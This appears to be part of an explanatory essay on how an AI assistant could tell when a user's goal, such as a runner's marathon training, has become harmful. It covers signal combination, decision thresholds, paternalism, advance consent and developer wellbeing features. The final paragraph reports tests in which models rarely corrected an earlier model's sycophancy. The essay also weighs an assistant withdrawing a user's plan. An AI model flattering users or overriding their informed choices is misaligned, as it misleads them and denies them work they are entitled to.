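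| Regret | Displacement, a change of mind, a false belief once she learns the truth | Days to years | High | High | Low |
| Experience sampling | Wanting that outlasts liking, a change of mind | Weeks | High for one answer, moderate for weekly averages | Fairly high | Moderate |
| Longitudinal outcomes | Displacement, overshoot | Months to years | Moderate, with many other causes | Low | High |
| Physiological markers | Overshoot | Days to weeks | High for feelings, moderate for sleep and recovery | Fairly low | High |
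| Behavioural traces | Wanting that outlasts liking, displacement | Days to months | High, because motives vary | Moderate for the runner, high for the company | High |

Combining signals makes sense because their weaknesses differ. For example, outcomes are hard to distort but take time to appear, while regret can come quickly but is easy to talk someone out of.

### Adding up the evidence

Bayesian updating is simplest with odds. If p is the probability that running has become harmful, the odds are p/(1 − p), and each signal multiplies them by its likelihood ratio:

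new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Earlier examples started from a probability of 20 percent, which might suit a group in heavy training. An assistant that checks all its users year-round should start lower, so this invented example starts from 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19.

In August the runner says she regrets her training. If her report has a likelihood ratio of 6, the odds become 6 to 19 and the probability rises to 24 percent. She has also paused her plan three times and resumed it within a day each time, a pattern with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the two signals are independent, the odds become 24 to 19 and the probability rises to 56 percent.

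Independence here means that within each group, harmed and unharmed, runners who report regret are no more likely than the rest to show failed pauses. One bad week could easily break this condition. If she slept badly, argued with her manager and strained a calf, she might both regret her training and keep pausing it, whether or not running had become harmful. The failed pauses might then have a ratio of only 1.5, which gives a probability of 32 percent.

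The table shows how this could happen among 2,000 runners.

| | Harmed | Not harmed | Share harmed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All runners | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Report regret | 60 | 190 | 24% |
| Report regret and show failed pauses, if independent | 24 | 19 | 56% |
| Report regret and show failed pauses, if bad weeks cause both | 36 | 76 | 32% |

In both versions, failed pauses appear in 40 percent of all harmed runners and 10 percent of the others, so a study of that signal alone would report a ratio of 4. The versions differ in how often the two signals appear together. When bad weeks cause both signals, they appear together 50 percent more often among harmed runners and four times as often among the others.

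Adding more signals doesn't solve the problem if they overlap. If five signals each have a likelihood ratio of 4 alone, multiplying the ratios raises the probability of harm from 5 to 98 percent. But if each signal after the first adds a ratio of only 1.2 because of overlap, the correct figure is 30 percent. Two independent signals with ratios of 4 would give a higher probability, 46 percent.

Signals are more likely to be independent if they come from different weeks and different sources. Her report of regret in an easy week and her employer's count of her sick days over the summer overlap less than two answers she enters on her phone on the same evening. Measuring the overlap would require data on many runners who had both signals and whose outcomes are known. Without such data, the assistant could count only the strongest signal from any one week, which would leave the probability here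 at 24 percent.

The starting probability matters just as much. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. From that starting point, even a combined ratio of 24 would raise the probability to only 3.5 percent. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

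### When signals disagree

Averaging the signals into one score would hide some of the most useful patterns. If a person's mood is well above its usual level and their health is well below, the average looks like an ordinary month.

A good mood combined with falling health suggests overshoot. The runner may fall ill every month even though she loves her training and is proud of her times. Slow recovery in her easy weeks would support that interpretation.

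High wanting with low liking suggests that the person still feels the urge to run but no longer enjoys it. Hard but useful training can produce the same pattern, so it is stronger evidence if it persists through a week of easy training.

A lack of regret while outcomes worsen is harder to interpret. She may have stopped noticing what running has displaced, she may believe that her exhaustion proves the plan is working, or something else, such as a new manager, may be causing the decline. Suppose these three explanations start out equally likely, and that she would report no regret 50 percent of the time if the first were true and 90 percent of the time if either of the others were. Her lack of regret then lowers the probability of the first from 33 to 22 percent and raises the other two to 39 percent each. The second and third are still equally likely, so the assistant has to ask her what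 she thinks is behind the decline. It could also point out that she had breakfast with her sister on eleven Sundays in the spring and only two since June, and ask whether that is what she wants.

If instead she has regrets but her health and mood are good and her friendships are steady, she may have changed her mind about what matters, or she may be comparing a good year with an idealised one. Asking her whether she still wants to run the race may be enough to find out.

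### The threshold for acting

How sure the assistant needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm, which is acting when nothing is wrong, and C_M the cost of a miss, which is failing to act when running has become harmful. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)C_F and the expected cost of doing nothing is pC_M. Acting is better when

pC_M > (1 − p)C_F, or p > C_F/(C_F + C_M).

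Suppose that failing to catch a harmful plan does the runner 20 points of harm, and a needless question does 1. Asking is then worthwhile when the probability that the plan is harmful is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. Stopping, meaning that the assistant withdraws her plan, does 10 points of harm if the plan was good for her, so it is worthwhile when that probability is above 10/30, or about 33 percent.

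At 24 percent, the assistant should therefore ask but keep helping. The formula supports stopping at 56 percent but not at 32 percent, so an assistant that treated one bad week as two independent signals would wrongly withdraw a plan. The starting probability of 5 percent is already just above the threshold for a question, so the assistant can check in occasionally even without a warning sign. Daily questions would be harder to justify, because their drawbacks add up and each new one is less likely to reveal anything.

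But the 33 percent threshold applies only if the choice is between stopping and doing nothing. Suppose a question would persuade her to ease off in three out of four cases in which running had become harmful. The expected loss is then 5p + (1 − p) from asking and 10(1 − p) from stopping. Stopping is better only when p is above 9/14, or 64 percent, so even at 56 percent the assistant should ask first.

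These results depend on whose interests count. If a company adds 4 points to the penalty for asking a question because it might lose her subscription, the threshold for asking rises from 5 to 20 percent. A company that mainly fears blame has the opposite incentive, to warn too often. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, warns that a rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't serve the person, could teach a model to care more about covering itself than about meeting the person's needs.

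### The dispute over paternalism

The formula treats interference as just another downside for the runner. Opponents of paternalism (interfering with people's choices for their own good) reject this because they think decisions about her own life are hers to make, even if she makes them badly. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to do anything. He also thought ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can.

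Both arguments apply to an AI assistant. It has only noisy signals about the runner, and it can't measure how much a race matters to her. If it serves millions of people, its mistakes about what makes a life go well will affect far more people than one overbearing coach could. Anthropic tells Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives. In a coding example, Claude may voice its concerns about an approach but should still carry out the user's wishes.

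The case for intervening starts from the limits of her stated desire. In January she asked for a time under three hours, but she did not ask to damage her hip. Mill himself allowed that someone may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, Mill thought others should normally only warn the person at risk. He made an exception for anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly, which might cover a runner overcome by an urge.

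The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). On his view, which he calls soft paternalism, others may intervene when a harmful choice isn't really voluntary, or intervene briefly to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism overrides choices that are informed and voluntary. Much of the dispute about the runner therefore depends on which form of reversal has occurred. If she has a false belief about the team, the assistant can tell her the club has dropped the event. If she has changed her mind, the assistant can ask, which gives her a chance to say so. If she has an urge she wishes she didn't have, there is a case for somewhat firmer action. But if she understands the risk to her hip and still prefers the race, only hard paternalism would justify stopping her.

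The assistant also takes part in her training, because it writes the 115 km weeks. It could decline to write them, as a human coach might, and she could still run. Declining interferes less than locking her out of her plan, though she might then follow a worse one she found online.

Anthropic's constitution accepts forms of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection." This test works well for its example of someone who wants a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. It is harder to apply to the runner, because her answer may depend on when she reflects.

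### Consent in advance

The runner could settle some of this herself before training becomes hard. Some people with recurring mental illness agree in advance how doctors should treat them during a relapse. These agreements are called Ulysses contracts, after Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In January the runner might agree to the following.

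| Signal | Agreed response |
|---|---|
| She logs a run on an injury she has reported | The assistant asks why on the same day |
| Her morning readings are still abnormal after two easy weeks | It holds her at 90 km a week until they recover |
| She overrides her weekly cap twice in a month | It shows her why she set the cap and waits a day before raising it again |

This agreement meets much of the objection to paternalism, since she chooses both the evidence and the response. It also limits what the assistant needs to collect. But it covers only what she thought of in January, and she may have good reasons to change it by August. She could cancel it on an urge to run if cancelling were instant, but never letting her cancel would bind her to wishes she may no longer have. Letting her cancel after a day's delay is a reasonable compromise when the agreed responses are this mild.

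ChatGPT already has a feature of this kind for emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult user can name another adult, who must accept the role within a week. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If they also see a serious risk, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but doesn't include the chat transcript. Users can remove the contact at any time.

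An arrangement for desire reversal could copy the named signal, the limited message and the right to withdraw. The human review would be harder to copy, because reviewers looking for a risk of self-harm know what they are trying to prevent, while someone reviewing the runner's year would have to judge whether a faster marathon was worth the missed breakfasts.

### A few seconds' delay

Mild responses can change behaviour considerably. The app One Sec interrupts people when they try to open another app they have chosen to use less. It shows a message, makes them wait a few seconds and then lets them continue or turn back. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* reports a six-week field experiment with 280 people. Participants turned back on 36 percent of their attempts to open a chosen app, and by the end they were making 37 percent fewer attempts than in the first week.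 Together, these changes reduced actual openings by 57 percent.

People who install such an app want to cut down, and they may install it when their use is unusually high, so some of the fall in attempts might have happened anyway. In a separate online experiment, the option to turn back had the strongest effect. The equivalent for the runner would be a short wait before she could raise her weekly cap, followed by a clear option to keep it at 90 km.

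*A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,039 existing users of One Sec for an average of 13.4 weeks. Over time, people tried to open the chosen apps less often but went ahead on a larger share of their attempts. The researchers interpret this as more intentional use, but it could also mean that people got used to the delay and began to tap through it. Use of the chosen apps seemed to rise when people took breaks from One Sec and to fall quickly when they returned, which suggests the delay works mainly while it is switched on. The app's creator is a co-author of both studies.

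Other evidence is less encouraging. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* tested mild nudges built from iPhone settings, but people's old patterns of phone use began to return after a few days. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* describes a randomised trial of an app that showed a full-screen prompt when people reached time limits they had set themselves. Participants spent less time on their most problematic apps and reported less problematic phone use overall. But they did not report significantly less problematic social media use or more confidence in their ability to control it. Ahmed and colleagues cite a review which found that strict lockouts worked better than notifications but often frustrated people.

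None of these studies tested people who had passed a desire reversal. One Sec's users already wanted to open certain apps less, and the delay helped them do that. But a runner who still wants to run 115 km a week may wait out the delay.

### What AI developers have done

In August 2025, ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions. OpenAI's example reminder has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". If One Sec's results carry over, a button that clearly ended the session might work better. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company does not measure success by time spent and that ChatGPT should help people think through personal decisions rather than decide for them. But OpenAI also treats users coming back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product is useful, and someone who had become dependent on ChatGPT would also come back every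 day.

OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025. Its definition includes attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is close to displacement. OpenAI estimates that an update reduced responses that fell short of its policy on reliance by about 80 percent. That figure measures what the model wrote, so it doesn't show whether users became less dependent. Clinicians who judged responses in sensitive conversations agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so some of the remaining failures may be matters of opinion.

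Most break reminders still depend on a timer. ChatGPT for Teens suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). California requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. A timer is simple and needs no sensitive data, but it can't distinguish an evening of revision from an evening spent avoiding friends. It also misses harm that builds up through short daily visits. Fewer than 2 percent of teenage users spend more than three hours at a stretch on ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, so a three-hour timer would reach very few of them.

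OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of teenagers' conversations with a break reminder, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Many of those conversations might have ended then anyway. Withholding the reminder from a random group would show how many.

Alerts can also fail to arrive. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Even if so, a parent who had just turned on alerts could have wrongly assumed that no alert meant nothing was wrong.

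Anthropic leaves more of the decision to the user. *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes an optional dashboard that summarises up to a year of a person's chats and asks questions such as what they want to keep doing themselves even if Claude could do it faster. Users can also set quiet hours or break reminders, and can dismiss either. These settings are a weak form of advance consent, but a year of records could give users the early baseline that a check for reversal needs.

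A model that has been helping with something for a long time may struggle to change course. Anthropic tested this by having newer models continue real conversations in which an older model may have been telling users what they wanted to hear. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, corrected course 10 percent of the time. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back more, did so 37 percent of the time, though testers sometimes found its pushback excessive. An assistant that has raised the runner's mileage every week since May might have the same difficulty. A model that had not written her plan could review the signals and decide whether to ask her about it.
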